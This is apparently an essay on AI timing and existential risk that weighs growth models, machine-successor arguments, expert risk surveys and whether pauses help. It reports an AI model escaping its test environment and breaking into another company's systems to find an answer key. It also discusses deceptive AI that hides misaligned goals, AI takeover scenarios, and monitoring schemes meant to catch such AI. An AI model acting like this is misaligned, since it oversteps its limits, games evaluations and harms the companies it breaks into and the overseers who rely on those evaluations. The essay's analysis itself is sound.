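Growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM. The safest growth rate can then be finite, because it balances the added transition risk against the state risk that faster progress avoids. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

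Suppose the world faces a 0.2 percent risk of extinction each year for 20 years, then builds an AI that has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction (the transition risk). If humanity survives the AI, the earlier danger ends. The risk over the 20 years (the state risk) is 3.9 percent, and the chance of surviving both the 20 years and the AI is 86.5 percent. Moving twice as fast halves the dangerous period and lowers the state risk by about two percentage points. The last column of the table gives the transition risk at which each speed is exactly as safe as the normal one.

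| Speed | Years before AI | State risk | Overall survival if AI risk stays at 10% | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 7.7% | 83.1% | 6.3% |
| Normal | 20 | 3.9% | 86.5% | 10% |
| Double | 10 | 2.0% | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| Immediate | 0 | 0% | 90% | 13.5% |

Doubling the speed of AI development is safer only if it raises the risk from AI by less than 1.8 percentage points. Even building the AI immediately could offset an increase of at most 3.5 points. Halving the speed is worthwhile if the additional 20 years bring the risk from AI below 6.3 percent.

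The safest speed in this example depends on how strongly haste affects the transition. For small risks, the total in percentage points is about

4/s + 10 × s^(ζ − 1),

where s is the speed relative to normal. With a ζ of 1.2, the total is lowest at 1.8 times the normal speed, which brings AI in 11 years. With a ζ of 2, it is lowest at 0.63 times the normal speed, which brings AI in 32. Both speeds are positive, so both agree with the 2025 result, but one calls for acceleration and the other for a slowdown. Knowing that the safest growth rate is above zero rules out permanent stagnation. It doesn't tell a government whether AI is currently moving too fast.

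The assumed hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year matters just as much. In reply to Rice, Trammell offered 1 percent per century as an illustration of today's level, with most of it coming from sources such as existing nuclear weapons. At that rate, waiting 20 years carries a risk of only 0.2 percent, and doubling the speed lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points. Trammell pointed out that Ord's much higher estimate for this century mostly reflects technologies that Ord expects people to develop later in the century. Someone who cites Ord's figure as a reason to hurry is therefore counting dangers that the world has not yet reached, including AI itself.

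### When safety follows its own calendar

All the results in favor of speed assume that every technology relevant to risk accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which this fails. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where x now stands for the danger that remains after safety measures have had their effect. These measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

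x = 1/(1 + t)²,

where t is time. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k), which is finite. At a k of 0.5 it is 2, and the chance of survival is 14 percent. At a k of 0.8 it is 5, and the chance is below 1 percent. Once k reaches 1, extinction is certain. Faster technology makes survival less likely at every step, because safety measures don't keep up.

AI may resemble this counterexample. Faster chips don't speed up legislatures, treaties or courts, and researchers may need time to understand a system before they can make it safe. Rice cited two related arguments. The researcher Wei Dai argued that a safe general AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, so slower growth leaves more time to work out how to build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to split among many people working in parallel than work on safe AI.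 If so, extra money and computing power help unsafe projects more than safe ones, which benefit more from extra years.

Another commenter replied that the resources people devote to safety matter more than the number of years available, since a poor and reckless society could waste a long delay. The objection is reasonable, and AI that can do safety research strengthens it, because faster AI progress would then produce faster safety progress. But capabilities and safety have to accelerate about equally for the original result to apply, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to use this kind of AI to improve capabilities than to improve safety.

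The economist Li Gan applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's framework, state risk builds up each month that a company operates an AI model, and each move to a stronger one carries transition risk. Safety research accumulates month by month and reduces both risks for all later models.

Gan's scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. With a 12-month pause for safety research at the start, the risk is 40 percent. Gan took the 40 percent figure as given and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to reach it, so the figure is not evidence that pausing lowers the risk.

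The pause adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the early models are not very dangerous, and it lowers the later risk from 1.39 to 0.49. It would be worthwhile even if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes, as long as it removed about 2 percent of the later risk. But if a company waited to pause until just before the last step, with its most dangerous model already in use, the risk in the first month of the pause would be more than 40 percent. A late pause is safe only if the company can keep the model confined, as Bostrom assumes when he recommends one.

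Some commentators have used *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, published by Faster, please!, concludes that slower AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM writes that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of a permanent freeze if the hazard rate never falls. A two-year pause adds two years of today's hazard, which is about 0.2 percentage points at the rate in the 2024 simulation. A pause on frontier AI would also let vaccines, clean energy and most other research advance, whereas *Existential Risk and Growth* analyses a general slowdown.

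Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner. They also acknowledge that supporting protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technological development.

### Whether money can buy safety

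David Thorstad objected to the earlier version of the model because it ties danger to consumption. According to Harris's (2023) summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the worst risks come from technology. Consumption is a plausible cause of climate change, since people who drive and fly less emit less carbon. But people can't make an engineered virus or a hostile AI much less dangerous by buying fewer things.

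Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to this criticism. This is partly right, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly, even if people consume the same share of what they could. But people still lower the risk by giving up consumption, and in the equation a large enough sacrifice can bring the risk as close to zero as they like. The model also assumes that β is larger than α, so that people can always offset the danger of new technology without becoming poorer.

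That guarantee is doubtful for AI. A commenter on the 2019 post suggested that once people know how to build a dangerous AI, the damage may be done, whether they build one copy or a hundred. If anyone can download such a system, even a rich society willing to spend half its income on safety may find little that works. Money would still help before that point, by paying for research, security and inspections. The wealth effect is therefore more convincing for dangers that governments can monitor and contain than for those that a single mistake makes permanent.

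### Rivalry between states

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objects that the model assumes a single planner makes the best decision for the world. He calls this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Shulman observes that under such a planner there would be no nuclear arsenals, the world would have prepared properly for covid-19 after earlier coronaviruses, and no company or country would feel pressure to take risks with AI for fear of losing a race.

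Shulman gives two reasons why real decisions differ. Even the largest country contains only a fraction of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill, so it receives only a fraction of the benefit of preventing one. Fear of conquest can also lead countries to build dangerous weapons, however rich they are. If governments could solve these problems, he argues, the world could already be both rich and very safe. More wealth won't solve them if governments can't.

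His first reason greatly affects the estimated risk. Suppose the government in the 2024 simulation counts only a twentieth of the loss from extinction. By a rough calculation, the hazard rate then peaks about a century later and about nine times higher, and the probability of long-run survival falls from 65 percent to around 2 percent. But in this model the hazard rate still falls eventually, and faster growth still lowers cumulative risk by shortening the dangerous period.

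Fear of rivals is a bigger problem for the argument, because it might keep the hazard rate high forever. Survival would then depend on rivals agreeing to limit what they build. If diplomats need decades to reach such agreements and faster technology doesn't help them, the counterexample with the fixed calendar applies, and slower progress makes survival more likely. Faster progress might still help if wealth or better monitoring technology makes agreements easier.

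Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion can fail when policy is bad. They cite *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far too little about catastrophic risk even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Growiec and Prettner likewise expect risk to rise and then fall as wealth grows, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a general slowdown lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They call for more research on how policy fails in practice.

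That puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow all technology, which seems fair. It is less fair to put it on people who want to slow only AI, since they can accept everything the model implies about general growth and still think AI is advancing faster than the measures that would make it safe.

Rivalry also limits what a single country can achieve by slowing down. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a leading country with a rival six months behind. In the model, some rules that make the leader's AI safer raise the risk for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late, when a rival that catches up will already have very capable systems.

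## Two objections to longtermist caution: machine successors and unpredictable effects

Bostrom, Ord and Jones all treat human extinction as the loss of the entire future that would otherwise have followed. Matthew Barnett thinks this is right for an asteroid but wrong for AI. He also doubts that anyone can predict how speeding up or slowing down AI would affect the very distant future. If either objection succeeds, it removes the largest number in the case for caution.

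### Replacement instead of an empty world

An asteroid that killed everyone would probably also stop complex life from evolving again and spreading into space. AI systems that killed everyone would still be running afterwards. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects that they would build a civilization of their own, which could settle the galaxies that people would otherwise have settled. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". His argument has four premises:

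1. Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of speed counts the lives that would never exist if intelligent life from Earth disappeared.
2. AI able to destroy humanity would probably outlast it, build a civilization and expand.
3. An AI takeover would therefore kill about eight billion people but leave the long-run future largely intact.
4. AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure diseases and make people rich.

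Barnett concludes that society should weigh the risk from AI mainly against its benefits for people alive today, though he still regards AI replacing humanity as a disaster.

The second premise fails for some of the ways AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, commenting on Barnett's essay, points out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon long before AI could look after itself. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. If one in five AI-caused extinctions left no working AI behind, an AI-caused extinction would on average destroy a fifth of the long-run future's value, even if surviving AIs had lives as good as ours.

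Another commenter objects to the fourth premise. Barnett writes that people could direct powerful AI toward curing ageing "just as easily" as toward destroying humanity. But the two outcomes need not be equally likely, even though both require powerful AI. A cure for ageing requires an AI to pursue one particular goal that people want, whereas killing people could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale.

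### Output, human welfare or any welfare

Whether replacement would be a loss to someone who favors growth depends on why they favor it. If only output matters, an AI takeover need not be a setback, since an economy without people could keep building power stations and computers for millions of years. Cowen does not hold this view, because he values wealth for the wellbeing, creativity and discovery it supports.

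Some people in the AI industry come closer to it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, criticizes them in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) and calls them "accelerationists". In his account, they see greater intelligence as the natural direction of evolution and would accept human extinction along the way. He quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said extinction "would be OK" if people were really holding the universe back.

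If human welfare is what matters, AI replacing humanity would be as bad as an asteroid wiping it out. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes two reasons philosophers give for thinking extinction worse than the deaths it involves. Some point to the flourishing lives that would never be lived. Others think humanity is itself valuable and that people should conserve it. An AI civilization might contain flourishing lives, but it would not conserve humanity.

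In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) calls the second view "human species preservationism" and rejects it because it favors one species. He notes that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to lower extinction risk by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die in the meantime.

Hendrycks defends a kind of favoritism with a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to them. A critic in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replies that, on the theory's own figures, a family dog has about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Eigenism would also be an awkward choice for a longtermist, because people in the year 2300 have only weak connections to anyone alive today. A theory that gives little weight to machines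 because of their weak connections to us would probably give little weight to those future people too.

Cowen's argument for growth counts future people even though nobody knows who they will be. Someone who reasons this way has less justification for ignoring conscious machines merely because they are not human. Barnett's objection is therefore most serious for longtermists who care about welfare wherever it occurs. Some of them might even prefer that machines replace people, if machines could produce more welfare from the same resources. Barnett accepts that utilitarianism could have this implication, and Hendrycks regards it as a reason to keep utilitarians from guiding AI development.

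### The cost of a takeover

Let w be the value of the successors' future as a fraction of the value of ours. If humanity would otherwise have T good years ahead, a takeover loses (1 − w) × T of them. When survival is likely, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a takeover by more than about

1 / ((1 − w) × T).

| Value of the successors' future compared with ours | Loss from a takeover, if T is a billion years | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay | The same cut, if T is 10,000 years |
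|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 billion years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 500 million years | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99 percent | 10 million years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| 100 percent | none | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |

If the future of machine successors is worth half as much as ours instead of nothing, the cut in risk required to justify caution only doubles. The case for caution weakens greatly only when their future is worth almost as much as ours.

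Someone who goes by expected value and is unsure of w would use its average. If they are 90 percent sure that the successors' future would be as good as ours, and think it would otherwise be worthless, the average is 90 percent. The expected loss from a takeover is then still equivalent to 100 million years of a billion-year future.

David Denkenberger made a similar point in reply to Barnett. He argued that to ignore the long run, one has to think the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion. Barnett thinks the successors' future could be better or worse than ours and sees no strong reason to expect either, but he does not claim that the two would be that similar. The long run can be ignored only if the better and worse possibilities cancel out almost exactly, and not knowing which is more likely does not show that they do. If the successors' future were worth slightly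 more than 100 percent of ours on average, the long-run case would favor replacement.

### What the successors' lives might be like

One reason to put w near zero is that the machines might feel nothing. Bostrom described such a future as a Disneyland without children. Barnett replies that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Octopuses and people both appear to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could copy that processing. The machines' lives could have value even if their goals were strange, since an AI might enjoy making paperclips much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

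These are reasons to take machine consciousness seriously, but they leave much doubt. Octopuses show that experience can arise in nervous systems very different from ours, but not that it can arise without a nervous system. The theories Barnett cites might also be wrong. If the successors had a 70 percent chance of being conscious, and their future would be worth as much as ours if they were, w would be 0.7.

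The form the machines' consciousness takes also matters. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's critics, suggests that the machines might have only brief experiences that begin and end with each task, or might form a single enormous mind. Either kind of civilization could produce as much as billions of people do while containing far less welfare, or welfare that is very hard to compare with ours.

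The successors' values might also lead them to create little worth having. Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, compares unaligned AI (AI that does not share human preferences) to a corporation rather than a child, and imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximize profit. Barnett expects AI trained on human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. He also thinks people set a low standard for comparison, because most would rather preserve wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals in them, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. If welfare arises mainly as a by-product of economic activity, he sees no reason to expect less of it from an economy run by machines.

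Ryan Greenblatt, who works on preventing AI takeover, disputes this in a comment on Barnett's 2024 essay. He expects most future value to come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, which could produce far more welfare from the same computing power than ordinary production would. This might not require many altruists. If 10 percent of people wanted to use their resources this way and the other 90 percent wanted status goods, such as land on Earth, the altruists could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

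Barnett answers that unaligned AIs might care even more about creating welfare than people do. That is possible, but we know that some people care about it, and nobody knows what the AIs would want. An AI that had killed eight billion people in a takeover would also have shown that it gave their welfare little weight, so it would be surprising if it then devoted itself to the welfare of others. Barnett describes today's models as ethical in the vast majority of their conversations, but this is evidence that a takeover is unlikely, and much weaker evidence about the kind of AI that would carry one out.

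The inference isn't certain. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, asks whether other primates would have welcomed a human takeover. Humans treated many species terribly and still built societies with a great deal of welfare.

Bad values would do the most harm if they became permanent, which writers on the subject call lock-in. Richardson hopes that human morality will keep improving because people's minds differ and their cultures keep changing. The values of a civilization run by one AI, or by many copies of it, might never change. Its future could be worse than nothing, for example if it contained vast numbers of suffering beings. If w were −50 percent, the loss from a takeover would be 1.5 billion good years instead of one billion.

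People could also lock in a bad future. Hendrycks cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by AI. The relevant comparison is with the future humans would probably create, which may be far from the best possible.

But if people and unaligned AIs would both waste most of their opportunities, someone who cares about welfare, regardless of whose it is, has another reason not to rush. Greenblatt argues that a carefully designed successor, with moral views most people could accept, would then be worth far more than either. If its future would be ten times as good as ours or an unaligned AI's, an accidental takeover would lose nine tenths of the possible value, even though the result would be no worse than our own future. The critic of Hendrycks in the forum thread likewise observes that anyone who wants machines to flourish still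 has to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would not aim at anyone's wellbeing.

### If humanity will lose control anyway

Barnett also replies to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the day when humans lose control to machines. Prevention would then gain only the extra time humans remain in charge, which might be centuries but would be almost nothing compared with a billion years.

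Denkenberger agrees that humans will probably lose control eventually, but points out that Barnett's answer treats this as certain. If the chance of eventually losing control is 99 percent, preventing a takeover now still leaves a 1 percent chance that humans stay in control for good. With a billion-year future and w at 50 percent, that chance is worth five million good years, so a one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the probability of takeover by one in five million.

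Denkenberger goes further and says that the stakes would be astronomical even if eventual loss of control were 99.9999999 percent likely. They might be, compared with the lives of people today, but delay also loses long-run value. On the same assumptions, a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control is worth only half a good year, which is less than the year lost to the delay.

Barnett's argument also has an awkward consequence. If the successors' future really would be as good as ours, a takeover would cause no long-run loss, but delay still would. On Bostrom's lower estimate, each second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Unless delay also postponed the end of civilization, an impartial longtermist ought to accept the deaths of all eight billion people to bring the machine civilization forward by one second.

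Barnett doesn't draw this conclusion. He compares the deaths in a takeover with the lives that AI could save, and leaves out the potential lives lost to delay. The replacement argument alone doesn't justify leaving them out, so he also needs his second objection, that nobody can predict effects so far in the future.

### Predictions over billions of years

Economists have studied housing policy for decades and still disagree about what a given rule will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Barnett therefore thinks no one can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He points out that hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of a calculation that it would benefit people in the distant future. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard, so anyone who wants a delay for the sake of the far future has to show that its effects would be permanent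 and would not "wash out" as later events overwhelmed them.

Cowen (2023) made a broader version of this objection in a Marginal Revolution post on AI and existential risk. He wrote that most Americans have lived "outside of history", in a period of physical safety without radical technological change. He argued that AI will end that period and that nobody can foresee what will follow. When Gutenberg built his printing press, nobody predicted the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or the spread of the works of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen argued that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

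Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about the long-run effects of AI. He says extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other specific future. He thinks arguing about the subject makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complex society might adapt. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, but concludes that "we should take the plunge."

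The essayist Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and that would be a reason to worry.

Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work, one of which is to use the historical record. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began has killed everyone, which suggests a very low risk. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. The record does not show which comparison fits AI.

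It also has a gap that more historical evidence could not fill. People can look back only on technologies that humanity survived, so they would see a perfect record of survival whether the risks had been small or large.

Another approach is to treat extinction as one of a hundred scenarios and give it a 1 percent chance. This fails because the probability would depend on how finely someone divided the other scenarios. Or Cowen might mean that a danger counts for nothing until somebody proves it. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reports that he has said elsewhere that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Alexander compares this to early statements that there was no evidence that covid-19 could spread between people, made before anyone had studied the matter.

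Alexander puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 33 percent and asks Cowen for a number. He adds that someone with no information should say 50 percent. That figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is also the weakness of counting scenarios. But Alexander is right on his main point, that Cowen cannot infer a low risk from complete uncertainty without further evidence.

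Cowen has a better argument, which is that no "ongoing stasis" is available. He thinks the world will become more dangerous with or without AI, so people who refuse AI will face upheaval without getting its benefits. AI might also help with other existential risks. These are reasons to doubt that waiting is safe, but they also rest on predictions. Concluding that going ahead with AI is the better choice requires estimating how dangerous the world would be without AI and comparing that with the danger from AI.

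### Why extinction is easier to predict

The effects of most policies fade because later generations make their own choices. If a city builds too few houses, its next government can build more. Extinction leaves nobody to make those later choices. We can predict that if humanity dies out this century, no humans will be alive in a million years, without knowing anything about politics or technology at that time.

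Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss this doubt as the "intractability objection" in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They distinguish efforts to speed up progress from efforts to prevent extinction or to influence which long-lasting state the world enters. The distinction matters because faster progress affects the far future only if its effects persist through later events, whereas extinction is permanent.

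Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, suggests that some broad outcomes are predictable even when the details are not. A person who had never seen a rainforest could guess that its animals ate and drank, but not which animals lived there. An observer five million years ago who learned that humans were about to evolve might have predicted that they would come to dominate chimpanzees and, with less confidence, that chimpanzees would become rarer, even though the observer could not have predicted cities.

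Barnett can reply that AI is a special case. An asteroid would predictably leave no civilization, whereas after an AI takeover we could safely predict only that humans would be gone. That is enough to justify caution for a longtermist who values only human welfare. One who values the welfare of any being must also predict whether the machines' future would be better or worse than ours, which is much harder.

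Guthmann argues that nobody knows whether a human civilization that spread across the universe would contain more happiness than suffering. If that is as uncertain as Barnett thinks long-run effects generally are, we can't tell whether even the extinction of all intelligent life would be good or bad in the long run, and Bostrom's argument fails for asteroids as well. Barnett accepts the argument for asteroids, so he thinks people can make some judgments about the value of the distant future.

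His proposed test, whether an effect would wash out, is still the right one, but a small chance that the effect will be permanent can be enough to pass it, as in Denkenberger's example.

### The same doubt applied to growth

If nobody can predict effects beyond a few decades, nobody can claim that faster growth today will benefit people in 500 years. Cowen's case for growth depends on such claims, yet he says in his essay on AI that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical new technology.

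Cowen could answer that growth has a long record of improving lives, and that this record is a better guide than any specific story about the future. That is reasonable for ordinary growth but less convincing for growth driven by AI, which may fall outside the range of outcomes to which he said his arguments best apply.

Rob Wiblin demands that people who cite Clancy's calculation count both sides of the decision, and that applies here too. If the generations that extinction would prevent are too uncertain to count, so are the long-run gains from compounding growth. It is inconsistent to count wealth in 2300 as a benefit of AI but dismiss the risk that nobody will be alive then as too speculative.

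Barnett mostly avoids this inconsistency because he defends faster AI development by its effects on people now alive. But Grilo suggests that predictions fail after a certain amount of change rather than a certain number of years. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, he would expect predictions to be useful for only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. Grilo offers this in support of Barnett, but it also weakens Barnett's forecast that AI medicine would save most of the people who would otherwise die during a ten-year delay, because those lives would depend on what happened during the fastest technological change in history. Guthmann tells Barnett, "You can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed." He adds that drug approval alone takes at least seven years, so even if AI could design new drugs in 2030, the drugs people take would change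 little before the early 2040s.

These near-term benefits could still matter to a longtermist. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Barnett suggests that concern for the near future may be the best approximation to longtermism if most effects wash out. Helping people now might spread good values that last, or the near future might be the only part anyone can reliably influence. But this is not a longtermist case for growth in Cowen's sense, because it doesn't depend on growth compounding over centuries. Someone who cared nothing about the distant future would have the same reasons to want AI soon.

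The near-term case also has to allow for waiting. Barnett writes that delaying AI is probably harmful on balance for people now alive if the chance of extinction is below one in three, but he bases this on Jones's results for log utility, which leave out the option of launching later. In the earlier example with a launch risk of 30 percent, just under Barnett's limit, people alive today did best by waiting about five years. Barnett grants that a brief pause could help them if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

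## Whether slowing AI would reduce the risk

Each timing model requires the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and the rate at which waiting lowers that probability. Researchers have published many estimates of the probability but very few of the rate, which the models simply assume. Barnett questions whether this rate is high when he doubts that a pause would make AI much safer.

### How likely a catastrophe is

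In the largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of these respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

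Another 661 researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this figure should have been the lower of the two. The wording of the question evidently changed the answers by several points.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers, and someone who gives every respondent's view equal weight should use the mean. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 wave, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

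Forecasters with good records on other subjects are less worried. In the 2022 tournament that Clancy used for biological risk, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it a 3 percent chance. According to Rose Hadshar, the tournament had four stages of deliberation, so hasty answers alone don't explain the gap.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It covers a different outcome, a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Experts gave one probability of this if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and another if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

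| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% or 10% |
| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | June to October 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | May to June 2026 | More than 10% of people killed by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | May to June 2026 | More than 10% of people killed by 2100 | 10% |

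Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Yoshua Bengio at 20. These people are not all estimating the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive.

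The estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the researcher survey. People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most. A range of 5 to 20 percent covers the middle of the expert figures, but nobody has a way to show that the superforecasters are wrong.

### What slower progress might do to the risk

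The 2026 forecasts come closest to estimating how delay affects the risk. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

The eight points can't all be credited to a pause, because the experts compared a world where AI is hard to improve with one where it is easy to improve. If AI is hard to improve, some dangerous systems may not exist until late in the century. That delay would lower the risk before 2100 without making those systems any safer when they arrive.

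The experts in the same survey apparently don't expect rapid AI progress to remove much of the risk from pandemics or nuclear war by 2100. With rapid progress, they put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent, with about 5 points coming from causes other than AI. With slow progress, they attributed roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI, so if AI's share is 2 points, the other causes again add up to about 5. These sums are approximate because medians don't add up exactly.

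Daniel Kokotajlo expects a much larger effect. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent under his proposed slowdown, which would postpone superintelligence by about ten years. That implies a fall of at least 35 percentage points, or 3.5 points per year of delay. But his plan also includes international inspections and open research, and the 15 percent estimate applies if governments adopt it. Gan's scenario uses numbers from Kokotajlo's group, so it isn't independent support.

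AI researchers as a whole are divided. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Slower progress was chosen by 35 percent, faster progress by 39 percent, and the speed at the time by 27 percent. Progress was slower then than it is now, so someone who wanted the 2023 speed might want a slowdown today.

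### More time for research and law

Delay could lower the risk by giving researchers more time with the systems most relevant to it. Suppose AI would go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in three months, and developers spent a tenth of their effort on safety, equivalent to about nine days of full effort. If they instead paused for two years at the start and spent half their effort on safety during the pause, they would have the equivalent of a full year, about 40 times as much. The extra work would not make AI 40 times safer, since researchers solve the easiest problems first, but it would probably make some difference.

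Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short. He expects developers to change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and to discover more than once that they must stop and retrain a system. He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem without AI help even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, as able as people but thinking 100 times faster, could solve it in a few years.

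His plan therefore has to produce trustworthy AI researchers before it can use them. It begins with AI systems that monitor one another and teams that keep trying to defeat the monitoring. The extra years achieve little if this stage fails. If it works, a year with human-level AI is far more useful than a year before it exists, which is also Bostrom's reason for pausing late.

Legislatures and regulators also need time. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in November his organization, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecast to 2027. If the survey and the November forecast are both right, AI research will probably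 be fully automated before any of these governments has restricted a release.

Governments can move faster than this in an emergency. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. But suspending access to a finished model is much easier than deciding which tests a new kind of system must pass and training people to run them.

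A slowdown that applied to everyone could also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. Kokotajlo compares safety measures to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. An AI company with a six-month lead that spends six extra months on tests loses its lead, unless its competitors have to run the same tests. The rule would have to bind all the leading developers, so a single company that paused voluntarily would not get this benefit.

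### Learning from use

Barnett thinks safety research during a pause would achieve little because technologies become safer mainly through use. Engineers made aircraft, elevators and anaesthesia safer by seeing what went wrong when people used them and fixing it. He believes language models have improved in the same way, since current ones follow instructions and safety guidelines more reliably than earlier ones. Stopping development would interrupt this process.

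Part of the objection doesn't apply to the usual proposals, which would stop the training of more capable models but leave existing ones in use. Companies would still see how their models failed and could correct them. But they couldn't learn from more capable models that hadn't been built, which Barnett considers the main loss.

A commenter on Barnett's essay, titotal, agrees that people learn to live with a technology as it spreads, but sees this as a reason not to accelerate. Learning from use takes time. An airline that replaced its whole fleet with a new design every month would never find out which faults appeared after a year. Barnett's examples therefore support continuous development at a pace that lets people respond to failures, and that pace may be slower than today's.

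The deeper disagreement is about whether dangerous AI would fail visibly while the damage was still small. Kokotajlo worries about an AI that realises its goals differ from its developers' and hides this until it no longer has to. If such a system were widely used, it would build up a long record of good behaviour and give no warning. Barnett replies that nobody has found evidence of this in current models, and that a mere logical possibility is a poor basis for policy.

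A 2026 incident fits both views. An OpenAI model exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Barnett's supporters can point out that people noticed and could respond. Kokotajlo takes the incident as a sign that models with longer-term goals would fail on a larger scale.

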